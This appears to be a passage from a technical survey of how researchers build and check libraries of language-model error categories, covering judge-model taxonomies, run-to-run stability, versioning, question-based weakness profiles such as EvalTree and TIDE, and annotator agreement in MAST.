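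Fixed libraries also become outdated. The hand analysis in *Scheherazade* started with categories from an earlier study but replaced them, partly because calculation errors no longer occurred and partly because missing steps now fitted into a broader category of wrong paths. Dropping an empty category makes a list easier to use, but it removes the record of errors falling to zero, which is the kind of progress a fixed library is meant to show. It also isn't clear that the calculation category should have been empty. The same analysis describes a model that made an incorrect calculation and repeated it until it reached its output limit, a failure that was evidently counted under another category.

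Ashury-Tahan and colleagues plan to update ErrorAtlas periodically as new models and benchmarks appear. If an update splits or merges categories, new counts will not be comparable with old ones unless someone also re-sorts the old failures. Re-sorting the original 7,049 would take only around 140 calls to the judge, because the case labels already exist and the judge sorts about 50 per call. Any mistakes in those labels would remain, because the judge would see only the labels, which are a few words each, and not the answers.

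## Would a second attempt produce the same library?

A judge model makes many small decisions when it merges case labels into categories. Because it samples its words partly at random, two runs over the same labels can produce different categories. Even without randomness, design choices can change the result. These include the order in which the judge reads the labels, how many categories it may keep, how specific they should be, and whether it may rewrite existing ones.

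### Six labels and two libraries

Suppose a judge has to merge six invented case labels, from word problems about prices and travel, and may keep only two categories. At least two results are sensible:

| Case label | Library A | Library B |
|---|---|---|
| Left out the return journey | Missing element | Misreads the question |
| Ignored the limit of ten passengers | Missing element | Misreads the question |
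| Gave one of the two solutions | Missing element | Unfinished answer |
| Stopped before converting to euros | Missing element | Unfinished answer |
| Took the second discount from the original price | Wrong quantity | Misreads the question |
| Charged a child the adult fare | Wrong quantity | Misreads the question |

Library A separates things the model left out from things it got wrong, while Library B separates trouble with the question from trouble finishing the answer. A team using Library A would probably tell the model to check its answer for completeness, while one using Library B might tell it to restate the conditions before it starts.

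The order in which the judge reads the labels could decide which library it produces. Suppose it reads three labels at a time and isn't allowed to change a category it has already made. If the first three labels concern the return journey, the two solutions and the discount, they describe two omissions and a wrong number, and the remaining labels fit those categories well enough. If the first three concern the passenger limit, the euros and the child's fare, two of them involve overlooked facts about passengers, which makes Library B more likely. If the judge were allowed to change categories, it could revise them after reading all six labels, but it could also rewrite categories that were fine.

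The six labels form three pairs that stay together in both libraries. With a cap of three categories, either order would probably end with those pairs. A cap of two forces the judge to merge two of the pairs, and more than one merge is reasonable. A cap of six would let every label have its own category, which would be perfectly repeatable but useless because no labels would be grouped.

Both libraries have one category with four labels and another with two, so their bar charts would have the same shape. Libraries can be stable across runs in their themes, boundaries or counts. Themes are stable if, for example, some category for omissions appears in every run. Boundaries are stable if the same failure goes into the same category every time. Counts are stable if each category receives the same number of failures, which can happen by coincidence even when the boundaries have changed.

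### Adding categories or merging lists in rounds

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge add categories while it reads but not change them. The paper is mainly about a panel of models that finds defects in long written reasoning, and the library demonstrates one use for the panel. Three open-weight models attempted each problem in AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition, 32 times. A panel of four other models then listed the defects in their reasoning.

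A single model turned these descriptions into a library in three passes. It first read the defects in mixed batches from all three models, alongside the library so far. It had to copy every existing category word for word and could add a new one only for a defect that fitted none of them. It then merged near-duplicates and froze the list at 8 categories and 56 subcategories. Finally, it assigned every defect to one of those subcategories.

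Mixing the batches is sensible because the earliest ones influence the list most under an add-only rule. If the first batches had all come from one model, its typical errors would have set the categories for the other two. But the mixing follows a fixed order, and a different order could still have produced a different list.

Wang, Singh and colleagues call their library a snapshot and say that a rerun can give slightly different labels and counts. They built it only once, so they expect the differences to be slight but have not measured them, and their own figures suggest that the change could be large. They used the library to sort 3,384 defects from another model, nemotron-3-super, and 927 of these fell into one subcategory, "extended reasoning on an uncorrected false premise". They put that subcategory under self-monitoring, which makes self-monitoring the largest category, with 33% of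 the defects. But a false premise is also a faulty claim, so a rerun could reasonably put the subcategory under logical reasoning. Without a change to any description, self-monitoring would then fall to 6% and logical reasoning would rise from 16% to 44%.

A second attempt could also put the same error in a different subcategory. The unfinished search in the Omni-MATH equation would fit "incomplete case analysis or verification", "missing cases or regions in decomposition" or "incomplete enumeration of valid configurations", which are spread across two categories.

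In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), Wang, Feng and colleagues avoid the influence of an early batch by having the model sort each batch separately. Deep-research agents answer hard questions by searching the web over many steps. Annotators marked the harmful passages in a collection of 2,790 trajectories, and three models explained in free text why each passage was wrong. After cleaning, this gave 4,631 short phrases. The researchers shuffled them, cut them into chunks of up to 80, and had a model merge them in rounds:

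| Stage | Number of lists | Error types per list |
|---|---|---|
| Separate chunks | 58 | 10 |
| First merger | 6 | about 18–25 |
| Second merger | 2 | about 14–20 |
| Third merger | 1 | 12–18 |

The researchers then edited the last list by hand. They merged synonyms such as "unsupported claim" and "unverified submission", and separated failing to check a source from using an unsuitable one. They wrote down what each type includes and excludes, and ended with 18 types in six families. To check the result, they mapped the types back onto every harmful passage, looked for rare types and easily confused pairs, and revised a few boundary cases.

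Merging in rounds can lose rare error types. A type that accounts for 1% of the phrases has about 46 examples, but on average less than one per chunk. Since each chunk yields only ten types, the model will probably fold a lone example into a broader type before it can be grouped with the others. Under the add-only rule, a single unusual defect can get its own subcategory, but the library then collects near-duplicates that the merging pass has to combine.

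Relabelling the data is a useful way to check whether the final types cover the errors and where two types could apply to the same passages. But it tests one library against the data that produced it. To test repeatability, the researchers would have to shuffle the 4,631 phrases again, rerun the mergers and compare the two lists, but their published procedure does not include this step.

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) takes its labels from five models of different families, which makes the library less dependent on one model's vocabulary. A model then merges the labels in pairs, and the result can depend on the order of the merges. For example, "unfinished answer" may be close enough to "missing step" to merge, and "missing step" close enough to "unjustified claim", although few people would merge "unfinished answer" with "unjustified claim".

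*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) allows categories to change but logs every change. After each batch of trajectories, a model decides whether to add a new category, merge it with an existing one, split one or flag a problem. The process stops when additions stay below a threshold for two consecutive rounds, which is the paper's test for saturation. However, the model is told to merge whenever it finds a compatible category, so additions would tend to slow as the categories widened, even if new kinds of behaviour kept appearing.

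### Evidence from repeated runs

Lu and colleagues ran their procedure three times for each combination of dataset and model, using different trajectories each time. The three libraries resembled one another more than they resembled libraries from other combinations. Similar libraries are harder to produce from different trajectories, but the comparison is still lenient because some of the other libraries describe agents doing entirely different work.

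Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, looked more closely at which themes recur. Their method, LOT, has a model describe how the reasoning of two other models differs, adding features to a list until a simple classifier can tell the two apart. The features are habits of reasoning, not errors, but the list grows much like the one in *Reasoning Jury*. Five runs on the same pair of models, with different random seeds, produced 93 features, which a clustering program sorted by meaning into 17 themes. Eleven themes appeared in at least four runs, three themes in three runs, two themes in two runs, and one theme in a single run.

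The lists differed far more at the start. During the first five updates, many features had appeared in only one or two runs, and most reached four runs only after the sixth update. A team that stops early to save money may therefore get a less repeatable list.

These results concern themes and are weak evidence of where each run drew the boundaries between features. The 17 themes allow at most 69 combinations of a theme and a run, yet there were 93 features. Unless the clustering program set some features aside as outliers, at least 24 were a run's second or later feature on the same theme. Different runs may well have split the themes in different places. This hardly mattered for Chen and colleagues' purpose, because the five lists distinguished the two models with an average accuracy of 97.2% and a standard deviation of 2.1 points.

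Ye, Counts and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of capping the number of categories in *From Images to Tasks*. They used TnT-LLM, from which ErrorMap took its merging step, to sort what people wanted when they uploaded images to Microsoft Copilot. Three runs with a cap of 10 produced 10, 10 and 9 categories, and three with a cap of 20 produced 8, 10 and 9. Doubling the cap made no visible difference, presumably because neither cap was low enough to restrict the number. A target, like ErrorMap's 25, may have more influence.

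Ye and colleagues conclude that their runs consistently converged on the same ten categories. To compare the runs, two researchers merged variants by hand, such as "Coding Assistance" and "Programming Assistance". Applying their merging table to the six Copilot lists gives a less tidy result:

| Final category | In the starting prompt? | Runs that produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Yes | 6 of 6 |
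| Knowledge | Yes | 6 of 6 |
| Text extraction | Yes | 6 of 6 |
| Spatial awareness | Yes | 6 of 6 |
| Language and text generation | Yes | 6 of 6 |
| Reasoning | Yes | 6 of 6 |
| Image editing and generation | No | 6 of 6 |
| Code generation | No | 5 of 6 |
| Data analysis | No | 4 of 6 |
| Document processing | No | 2 of 6 |

Only one run produced all ten categories. Six of the seven categories that recur every time were already in the prompt, because Ye and colleagues started from a list adapted from earlier benchmarks. The model could drop categories from that list, and one run on ChatGPT conversations ended without the text extraction and reasoning categories, but the list probably still accounts for much of the stability. A team that builds an error library from nothing may not get the same stability.

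*How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) compares TnT-LLM with a method called CLIMB. CLIMB converts each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups items whose embeddings are close. A language model then names the groups. The researchers ran both methods five times with each of five models, on 81 software issues that human experts had sorted into six categories. The size of TnT-LLM's list varied by one or two categories between runs, depending on the model. CLIMB's list stayed the same size with four of the five models, which is unsurprising because the researchers set the number of groups in advance.

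They also scored how much of the human list each run recovered, from 0 to 1. The gap between the best and worst of five runs was 0.03 to 0.16 for TnT-LLM and 0.03 to 0.11 for CLIMB. But these scores compare each run with the human list, not with the other runs, so two runs could each recover five of the six human categories, miss different ones, and get the same score. The dataset of 81 issues was the smallest of the eight in the study and the only one with a single level of categories. The researchers chose it because repeating everything would have cost about $2,300.

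A library's structure can also be stable while the boundaries between its categories are unclear. On a dataset of unreliable software builds, CLIMB produced both "Network Dependency Failures" and "Remote Dependency Connection Flakiness", and the models that applied the categories disagreed about which one covered a connection timeout. TnT-LLM had a single category for this, and every model chose it. Even if a pair like CLIMB's reappeared in every run, the count for each category could still depend partly on chance.

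TnT-LLM had trouble with the level of detail. The researchers instructed both methods to match the size of each human taxonomy, but for the deepest one, which has four levels and 92 entries, TnT-LLM produced 307 entries on average and CLIMB produced 83.

Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, measured themes and counts separately. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 1,000 records of customer feedback and asked it three questions, such as the top five reasons why customers write in, with ten runs for each question. For any two runs, they calculated

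theme churn = 1 − 2*M* / (*K*₁ + *K*₂),

where *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the numbers of themes in the two answers and *M* is the number that match in meaning. Two lists of five with one theme in common have a churn of 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

Bagal and colleagues tried three prompts, including one that required standard labels and stable boundaries. With the steadiest usable prompt, average churn was 0.765 when the model read all the records in one call, so typically only about one theme in four matched. Churn was 0.841 when the model analysed ten batches of 100 and then merged the results. In a third set-up, an agent consulted stored themes to which a system had already assigned every record. Churn fell to 0.104, and the counts for matching themes were identical.

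The high figures probably overstate how much a full library would change. A theme that slips from fifth place to sixth drops out of a top-five list and counts as lost. A broad theme in one run can also match only one of two narrower themes in another. Even so, the result for batches is a reason for caution about merging in rounds, because each extra model call gives runs another chance to diverge. The hand editing in the study of deep-research agents may reduce the problem.

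The agent retrieved existing assignments, so its perfect agreement on counts is less impressive than it looks. It would have retrieved wrong assignments just as reliably, and Bagal and colleagues say clearly that they measured stability, not correctness. They also kept the stored themes fixed between runs, so their experiment is good evidence for reusing one library but can't show whether a second attempt to build it would produce the same library.

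### Why a growing library needs versions

A frozen library works until errors appear that fit none of its categories. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an early taxonomy that lacked the failure types that turned out to dominate the project's own records, even though public taxonomies covered related ones. When that happens, someone has to change the library, which affects how people can interpret the old figures.

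Suppose a team sorts 200 failures in January and puts 60 of them, or 30%, under "Wrong quantity". In February it adds the category "Wrong base for a percentage". It then sorts another 200 failures, putting 35 under "Wrong quantity" and 25 under the new category. A chart would show "Wrong quantity" falling from 30% to 17.5%, although the model is making the same errors as before.

If all 25 cases would previously have counted as "Wrong quantity", the team can make the two months comparable by adding 35 and 25. If two categories are merged, the team can add their old counts. A new category that takes failures from several old ones is harder to handle. For example, "Unfinished answer" might include failures that would previously have counted as "Missing element", "Incomplete reasoning" or "Other", and the team can't calculate from the February figures how many January failures belong in it.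 The team then has to relabel at least the January failures in those three categories or start a new series of counts.

A version number therefore has to cover the definitions as well as the names, since rewording a definition can move a category's boundary without changing its name. It should also cover the judge model and its prompt, because a change in either can move failures between categories. A log like the one Lu and colleagues keep lets readers trace which categories split or merged. Wang, Singh and colleagues give each subcategory a permanent identifier and erase every old label before assigning new ones, so a defect that the model skips shows up as unassigned and is retried. If the old labels were not erased, a skipped defect would keep its label from the previous version, and the new counts would mix labels from both versions.

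## Should errors be grouped by the question or by the answer?

Much of the instability in these libraries comes from the wording of the case labels and the way a judge merges them. A team can avoid labelling and merging by sorting the questions instead of reading the wrong answers. It groups the questions by the ability they test, scores the model on each group, and looks for low scores.

The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same failures. Suppose a model answers 100 calculus questions and 100 questions on percentages, and someone reads its 40 failures:

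| | Formatting slip | Wrong method | Arithmetic slip | Failed | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculus | 20 | 6 | 4 | 30 | 100 |
| Percentages | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 |

Grouping by question makes calculus look like the weakness, because the model gets 70% of calculus questions right and 90% of percentage questions. Grouping by answer points to formatting, which accounts for 22 of the 40 failures. In most of the failed calculus questions, the model did the calculus correctly but wrote the result in a form the scoring program rejected, so teaching it more calculus would be a poor remedy.

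The main objection to grouping errors by question, made by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, is that a failure can have many causes, so a count of failures on differential equations doesn't show what went wrong. They also argue that success on a problem proves competence, but this is too strong for multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing. Their finding that many errors on reasoning benchmarks have little to do with reasoning supports the objection.

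Grouping errors under "calculus questions" requires no guess about their causes, and anyone can test the group by writing 100 new calculus questions and scoring the model on them. If the model fails about 30 again, the weakness is real, whatever its cause. A category such as "arithmetic slip" is harder to test because it doesn't predict which new questions the model will get wrong. Question groups also include the questions the model answered correctly, so they give an error rate. To work out a rate for the nine arithmetic slips, someone would first have to count how many of the 200 questions needed arithmetic.

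Deciding which ability a question tests still takes judgement. The jacket problem could belong with percentages or with questions that leave out a detail, and a long prompt may test several abilities at once. *CRAFT* (2026) handles prompts that test several abilities by pairing each prompt separately with each criterion used to mark it. It sorts 20,443 such pairs, so one prompt can count towards several abilities.

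A team can use both approaches. It can group errors by question to find where a model is weak, then read the answers in those groups to decide what to fix.

### How EvalTree builds its groups

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, set out a complete method for grouping by question. It has four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o mini, reads each question with a correct solution and describes the skill required in a short phrase, leaving out the details. For the jacket problem, this might be "calculating successive percentage discounts".
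2. An embedding model converts each phrase into an embedding, as in CLIMB.
3. A clustering program splits the questions into between 2 and 10 groups, choosing the number that separates them most cleanly. It then splits each group in the same way until no clean split remains.
4. Working from the bottom up, GPT-4o mini names each group by summarising the skills of the groups inside it.

The result is a *capability tree*. Its root contains every question, its branches are increasingly narrow skills, and each leaf is a single question. The tree is built without the tested model's answers, so it can be used for any number of models. But each skill phrase is based on one solution, so if a problem can be solved by algebra or by geometry, its place in the tree depends on which method that solution used.

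To find the weak groups, the user sets an accuracy threshold, τ. For each group, a binomial test gives the probability that a model with a true accuracy of τ would get so few questions right. If that probability is below 5%, the group counts as weak. With τ at 40%, a group of 20 questions counts as weak if the model gets at most 3 right, and a group of 100 if it gets at most 31 right. A small group therefore needs a much lower score to qualify. The default settings allow groups of five, but these can never qualify at this threshold, because a model with a true accuracy of 40% would get all five questions wrong about 8% of the time.

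A second rule determines how specific the reported weakness is. The program reports a weak group only if all its direct subgroups with at least 20 questions are weak too. If a model does badly on algebra overall but well on basic operations, the program moves down the tree instead of reporting "algebra", and may find the weakness only in abstract algebra. Once it reports a group, it stops searching that branch, so no question belongs to two reported weaknesses.

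The names of the reported groups form a *weakness profile*, a list of abilities the model does badly on. One entry might be "analyzing geometric relationships using trigonometric principles". On MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, GPT-4o mini got 49.1% of such questions right, compared with 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements.

The 5% limit applies to each test separately, and a tree contains many groups, so some will look weak by chance. Zeng and colleagues don't correct for this statistically and leave the user to allow for it when choosing τ.

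### What makes one weakness profile better than another?

Zeng and colleagues propose three criteria for a list of a model's weaknesses. The model should do badly on new questions that test each listed ability, the list should cover as many of the model's weaknesses as possible, and each entry should be neither too broad nor too narrow.

The EvalTree paper compares its method with two earlier ones. TextDiff shows a language model 50 questions that the tested model failed and 50 that it passed, and asks for 20 possible weaknesses. QualEval sorts the questions into a single flat list of 20 abilities. On new questions, accuracy was lowest overall on the weaknesses that EvalTree identified, though individual entries could be unconvincing. For example, EvalTree listed numeral systems as a weakness of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, but the model got 46.5% of new questions on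 the topic right, hardly below its overall 48.7%. TextDiff listed matrices as a weakness, but the model scored 60% on them.

Coverage is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses. Zeng and colleagues therefore simulated a model with ten weaknesses that they chose themselves. In one version, it had a 70% chance of answering an ordinary question correctly, a 14% chance if the question involved one of the weaknesses, and 2.8% if it involved two. Each method then received the simulated scores and listed ten weaknesses:

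| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Precision is roughly the share of questions under the listed weaknesses that involved a planted one. Recall is the share of questions involving planted weaknesses that the list covered. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are. QualEval's categories were broad, so they covered almost everything but had low precision. One planted weakness concerned Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's coefficients to its roots. EvalTree named the formulas, while the other two methods named polynomials or equations in general.

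The simulation suits EvalTree because the planted weaknesses are the kind of skills its tree contains. Zeng and colleagues didn't plant weaknesses such as dropping minus signs or ignoring the required format, which would have been hard to find with a tree of questions.

### Training a model on its weak groups

The third comparison tested whether a profile helps developers improve a model. For each strategy for generating training data, GPT-4o mini wrote 128 new questions and solutions, and the researchers trained a model on them. One strategy aimed the questions at the weaknesses in a profile and gave GPT-4o mini five examples from the relevant group. Another used only a general description of the benchmark, such as "general mathematical reasoning capability". With τ at 40%, EvalTree found nine weaknesses on MATH and five on DS-1000, a set of Python data science problems.

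| Model and benchmark | Before training | After training on EvalTree's weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B on MATH | 48.70% | 52.42% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on DS-1000 | 29.20% | 36.90% |

The second column of scores averages five training runs. On MATH, the gain of 3.7 points was 2.5 times the gain from general guidance, which was therefore about 1.5 points. The weaknesses EvalTree identified also led to larger gains than those identified by TextDiff or QualEval, with every strategy using the same number of questions.

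This is good evidence that a team can act on question groups without knowing why the model fails. A correct worked solution shows the method, the arithmetic and the expected format together, so training on it may help whichever one caused the error. The experiment is less relevant to a team deciding between giving the model a calculator and writing a clearer prompt, because that choice depends on the cause.

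Grouping by question also involves arbitrary choices. When Zeng and colleagues built the tree with a different clustering method, training on the resulting questions worked about as well on MATH (52.88%) but raised the DS-1000 score only to 33.36%. Nearly half of the DS-1000 gain therefore depended on how the clustering method divided the same questions.

A low-scoring group can also reflect a fault in the scoring. Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In a group about inclusive and ethical communication, GPT-4 ranked well below much weaker models such as Alpaca 13B. The group contained many toxic requests. When voters there chose between a toxic answer and a non-toxic one, which was often a refusal, they preferred the toxic answer 87% of the time, compared with 51% across the whole site. The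 researchers found the odd ranking by using the tree, but they had to look at the requests and answers to explain it.

### Do weak groups stay weak on new questions?

Being able to check question groups on new questions is an advantage only if the groups pass. Zeng and colleagues report that accuracy on new questions from weak groups was generally below the threshold. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *TIDE*, which presents a rival method. They took 3,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, built groups from half, and checked whether the weak groups had the same order of severity on the other half. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

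EvalTree's correlations on MMLU-Pro ranged from 0.10 to 0.80 for four models. A fifth model had no figure because none of the new questions matched a weak group. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the correlations ranged from −0.87 to 0.42. These results are compatible with those of Zeng and colleagues, since groups can all stay below a threshold while their ranking changes. But they are a reason not to use such a ranking to decide what to fix first.

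TIDE also groups questions, but it uses the models' scores to choose the groups. A language model reads the questions and proposes several ways to divide them, such as by topic or by number of steps. TIDE keeps the division that best separates questions a model tends to pass from those it tends to fail, while also showing differences between models. It then divides each group again. The correlations for these groups ranged from 0.70 to 1.00.

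A stable order matters less when the groups hardly differ in accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, the weak groups that TIDE found for Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were only about 1.5 points below each model's overall accuracy. Some of the more striking differences between models may also rest on very few questions. Chen, Li and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on microeconomic reasoning, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.4, and 77.8% on contract law, compared with 88.9%. All four percentages would fit groups of 18 questions, which would make the differences three questions and two questions.

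### Searching for failures and finding where they stop

EvalTree and TIDE can find only weaknesses that a benchmark's questions expose. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) generates new questions to look for failures and takes the wrong answers into account when grouping the failures.

The search starts from benchmark questions the tested model failed. A second model, GPT-5.2 in the main experiments, writes new questions in one of two ways. A "micro" step changes a detail of an earlier question, such as a name or an attribute, while a "macro" step proposes a question on a topic the search has not yet covered. The question writer can run Python and search the web to find the right answer. GPT-5.2 then compares the tested model's answer with the right one.

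With a budget of 100 new questions per benchmark, the program has to choose which earlier questions to build on. It gives each candidate *v* the score

*p*(*v*) + β √(ln *N*(*u*) / *N*(*v*)),

where *p*(*v*) is the share of new questions built on *v* that the model failed, *N*(*v*) is the number of attempts so far, *N*(*u*) is the number for the question above it in the search tree, and β controls how much the program favours neglected candidates. Suppose that *N*(*u*) is 12 and β is 1. A candidate with six failures in ten attempts scores about 1.10, while one with one failure in two attempts scores about 1.61. The program tries the second candidate next because it has much less evidence about it.

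After the search, GPT-5.2 describes how each wrong answer differs from the right one. The program joins this description to the question, embeds the combined text, and looks for dense clusters. It treats failures outside these clusters as noise.

A language model then describes each cluster. It might describe the weakness too broadly if it saw only failures, so it also receives successes for comparison. The program selects a few typical failures from the cluster's centre and some from its edge, and pairs each edge failure with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. Suppose the tested model fails the jacket problem but succeeds when the question states that members get 10% off the sale price. From the failures alone, the description might be "cannot combine two discounts". The success shows that the tested model can combine them when the question states what the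 second discount applies to, so the description should cover only questions that leave this out.

A description that contrasts failures with similar successes is better than one based on failures alone, because it predicts which questions the model will get right as well as which it will get wrong. How exact the boundary is depends on what the search has found, because the program compares each failure with the nearest success available. If the two differ in several ways, the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

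Huang and colleagues found more clusters this way than in failures on existing benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B had 19 clusters instead of 4, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 11 instead of 2. The researchers interpret this as evidence of a wider and finer range of weaknesses. But the search's micro steps produce many variations on one question, which will tend to form a cluster, so some of the increase may come from the search itself. For the same reason, the failure rates of 31% to 90% don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use.

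It is also unclear how far the clusters reflect the way the model went wrong, because the embedding includes the question. One cluster for GPT-5.2 concerned hyperfine splitting, a topic in spectroscopy, and a tree of questions could just as well have produced this category. When annotators saw four failures from one cluster and one from another, they picked out the odd one 93% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. This shows that the clusters are coherent, but annotators could often have identified the odd one by its subject.

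Many failures don't end up in any cluster. Huang and colleagues report the share of unclustered failures for five models, and it was between 32% and 51%. They also varied the clustering settings and looked at pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting. On average, these pairs shared a cluster under 55% to 82% of the settings, depending on the model. Huang and colleagues conclude that the method is not sensitive to these settings, but for the model with the lowest average, pairs were separated almost as often as they were grouped together.

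### A test with known weak groups

Checks on a weakness library usually rely on the same failures that produced it, or on people's opinion of whether the categories make sense. Neither shows whether the method missed an important weakness. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) used questions already labelled by subject or skill. They calculated which labelled groups a model often failed, then checked whether automatic methods could rediscover those groups without seeing the labels. This gave them an answer key that didn't depend on the methods they were testing. The simulation by Zeng and colleagues also had an answer key, but Stringham and colleagues used failures from real models.

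They wanted to explain a disappointing result from 2023. Mozannar and colleagues had taught people when not to rely on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the training didn't help people answer more questions correctly when using the model. There might have been no patterns worth teaching, the automatic method might have described them badly, or the study might have measured the wrong thing.

To decide which patterns are worth teaching, Stringham and colleagues used two quantities:

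coverage = wrong answers in the group / all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

They counted a group as error-prone if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning at least one answer in three was wrong. The calculus group in the invented example has a coverage of 75% (30/40) and an error ratio of 0.43 (30/70), so it would narrowly miss the cut-off.

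Such groups did exist in both question sets, MMLU and MathCAMPS. In MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of many subjects, all five mathematics subjects were error-prone for GPT-3.5 Turbo, as were two health subjects. MathCAMPS has 4,900 school mathematics problems labelled with 49 curriculum standards. GPT-3.5 Turbo had five error-prone groups there, with 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, with 11.2% of its errors, so question groups, or at least these ones, left out most of that model's errors.

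Stringham and colleagues then tested four methods. "Direct" gives GPT-4o all the failed questions and asks what they have in common. D5 contrasts failed questions with passed ones. IntegrAI, the method from the 2023 study, clusters embeddings and refines each cluster's description using similar examples from outside it. Mapper Graphs builds overlapping clusters and merges neighbours when this gives a better combination of coverage and error ratio. Another model, o3-mini, rated the best match for each known group from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect):

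| Tested model and questions | Known groups | Direct | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | 1 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MathCAMPS | 5 | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, MathCAMPS | 7 | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus, MathCAMPS | 4 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, MathCAMPS | 7 | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
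| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MMLU mathematics | 5 | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MMLU health | 2 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Descriptions rated 4 are generally detailed enough to be useful, while those rated 3 often leave out something important. For the standard on multiplying and dividing fractions, a description that mentioned fractions and whole numbers "in multiplication or division" got a 4, and one that emphasised addition and subtraction of fractions got a 2. The ratings seem reliable, at least for Direct, where a person's ratings agreed closely with o3-mini's (weighted kappa of 0.74 or 0.84, depending on how heavily one penalises large disagreements).

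Direct, the simplest method, did best overall, with an average of about 3.6. Its high score on MMLU mathematics is weak evidence of its ability, because every subject there was error-prone and a method could have scored well by just listing the subjects of the failed questions. IntegrAI never averaged above 3.25 on any set, even when it was also given the model's reasoning, which supports the suspicion that poor descriptions contributed to the 2023 result. False discoveries, meaning extra descriptions that match no known group, don't lower the score.

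Providing the model's written reasoning along with the questions raised the score in 10 of 27 comparisons, lowered it in 15 and left it unchanged in two. The answer key consists of question groups, so these results don't show that reading answers is unhelpful. A method that correctly identified a model's habit of dropping minus signs would have scored badly because no curriculum standard has that name. Nobody has a comparable key for answer groups, since the benchmarks record what each question tests but not how each model went wrong.

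Stringham and colleagues repeated the teaching experiment with a different measure. Twenty people, mostly doctoral students in language processing and their friends, saw 20 MMLU questions and said whether they would use the model for each. They then learned IntegrAI's descriptions from the 2023 study and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 improved, and the average gain was large relative to the variation between people (Cohen's *d* = 0.88, *p* = 0.0009).

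The size of this gain is uncertain. Five of the questions matched none of the descriptions, and the right response to them was apparently "uncertain". Accuracy on these five rose from 0% to 63%, but nobody could have known before the lesson that no description applied. If these questions counted towards overall accuracy, they alone raised it by about 16 percentage points. The whole gain was 11 points for people with graduate training in computer science and 20 for the others. Also, no control group judged the questions twice without a lesson.

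The lesson's effect varied by subject. Participants' accuracy rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, which the descriptions mentioned, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, which the descriptions left out. Participants had learned that the model does well on sociology, and they seem to have treated the moral questions as sociology. They expected the model to fail on 16 of the moral questions before the lesson and on three afterwards.

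## Do independent annotators put an error in the same category?

A category of wrong answers, unlike a group of questions, depends on which person or model reads the answers. Researchers often report agreement between annotators as one kappa for the whole library of categories, which can be high even when annotators hardly agree on some of them.

### How researchers made MAST

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which covers systems where several language models work together. Many later studies use it. The team began with open coding of about 150 traces. Three annotators then used a draft of the taxonomy to label small sets of traces separately, and met to discuss disagreements and revise the definitions. After three rounds, they had 14 failure modes in three groups: specification problems, misalignment between agents, and poor checking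 of the result.

The human annotators reached a kappa of 0.88. A judge model, OpenAI's o1, was given the definitions and some worked examples and reached a kappa of 0.77 against the human labels, so Cemri and colleagues used it to label traces that people didn't have time to read. The judge's raw agreement with the humans was 94%, but most of the 14 modes are absent from most traces. Based on the judge's kappa and raw agreement, a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with the humans about 85% of the time.

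The kappa of 0.88 shows that people who have discussed their disagreements can apply the 14 definitions similarly. Discussion can raise kappa by improving the written definitions, which also helps anyone who uses them later. It can also teach the annotators unwritten habits, such as blaming the earlier agent whenever two share a fault. Separating these effects would require giving the definitions to new annotators who weren't at the meetings. The judge model, o1, is the closest available substitute. Its lower kappa may mean that some rules were never written down, or just that o1 was worse at applying the definitions.

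Later users of MAST weren't at the meetings either. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team of forecasting agents whose estimates settled around a midpoint. The researchers found no MAST mode that fitted cleanly and chose mode 2.4 as the closest. They described it as agents holding different interpretations of the same target, but MAST defines it as information withholding. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries* (2026) points out that three other MAST modes, including step repetition, presuppose a shared process and don't arise when each agent keeps its own context.

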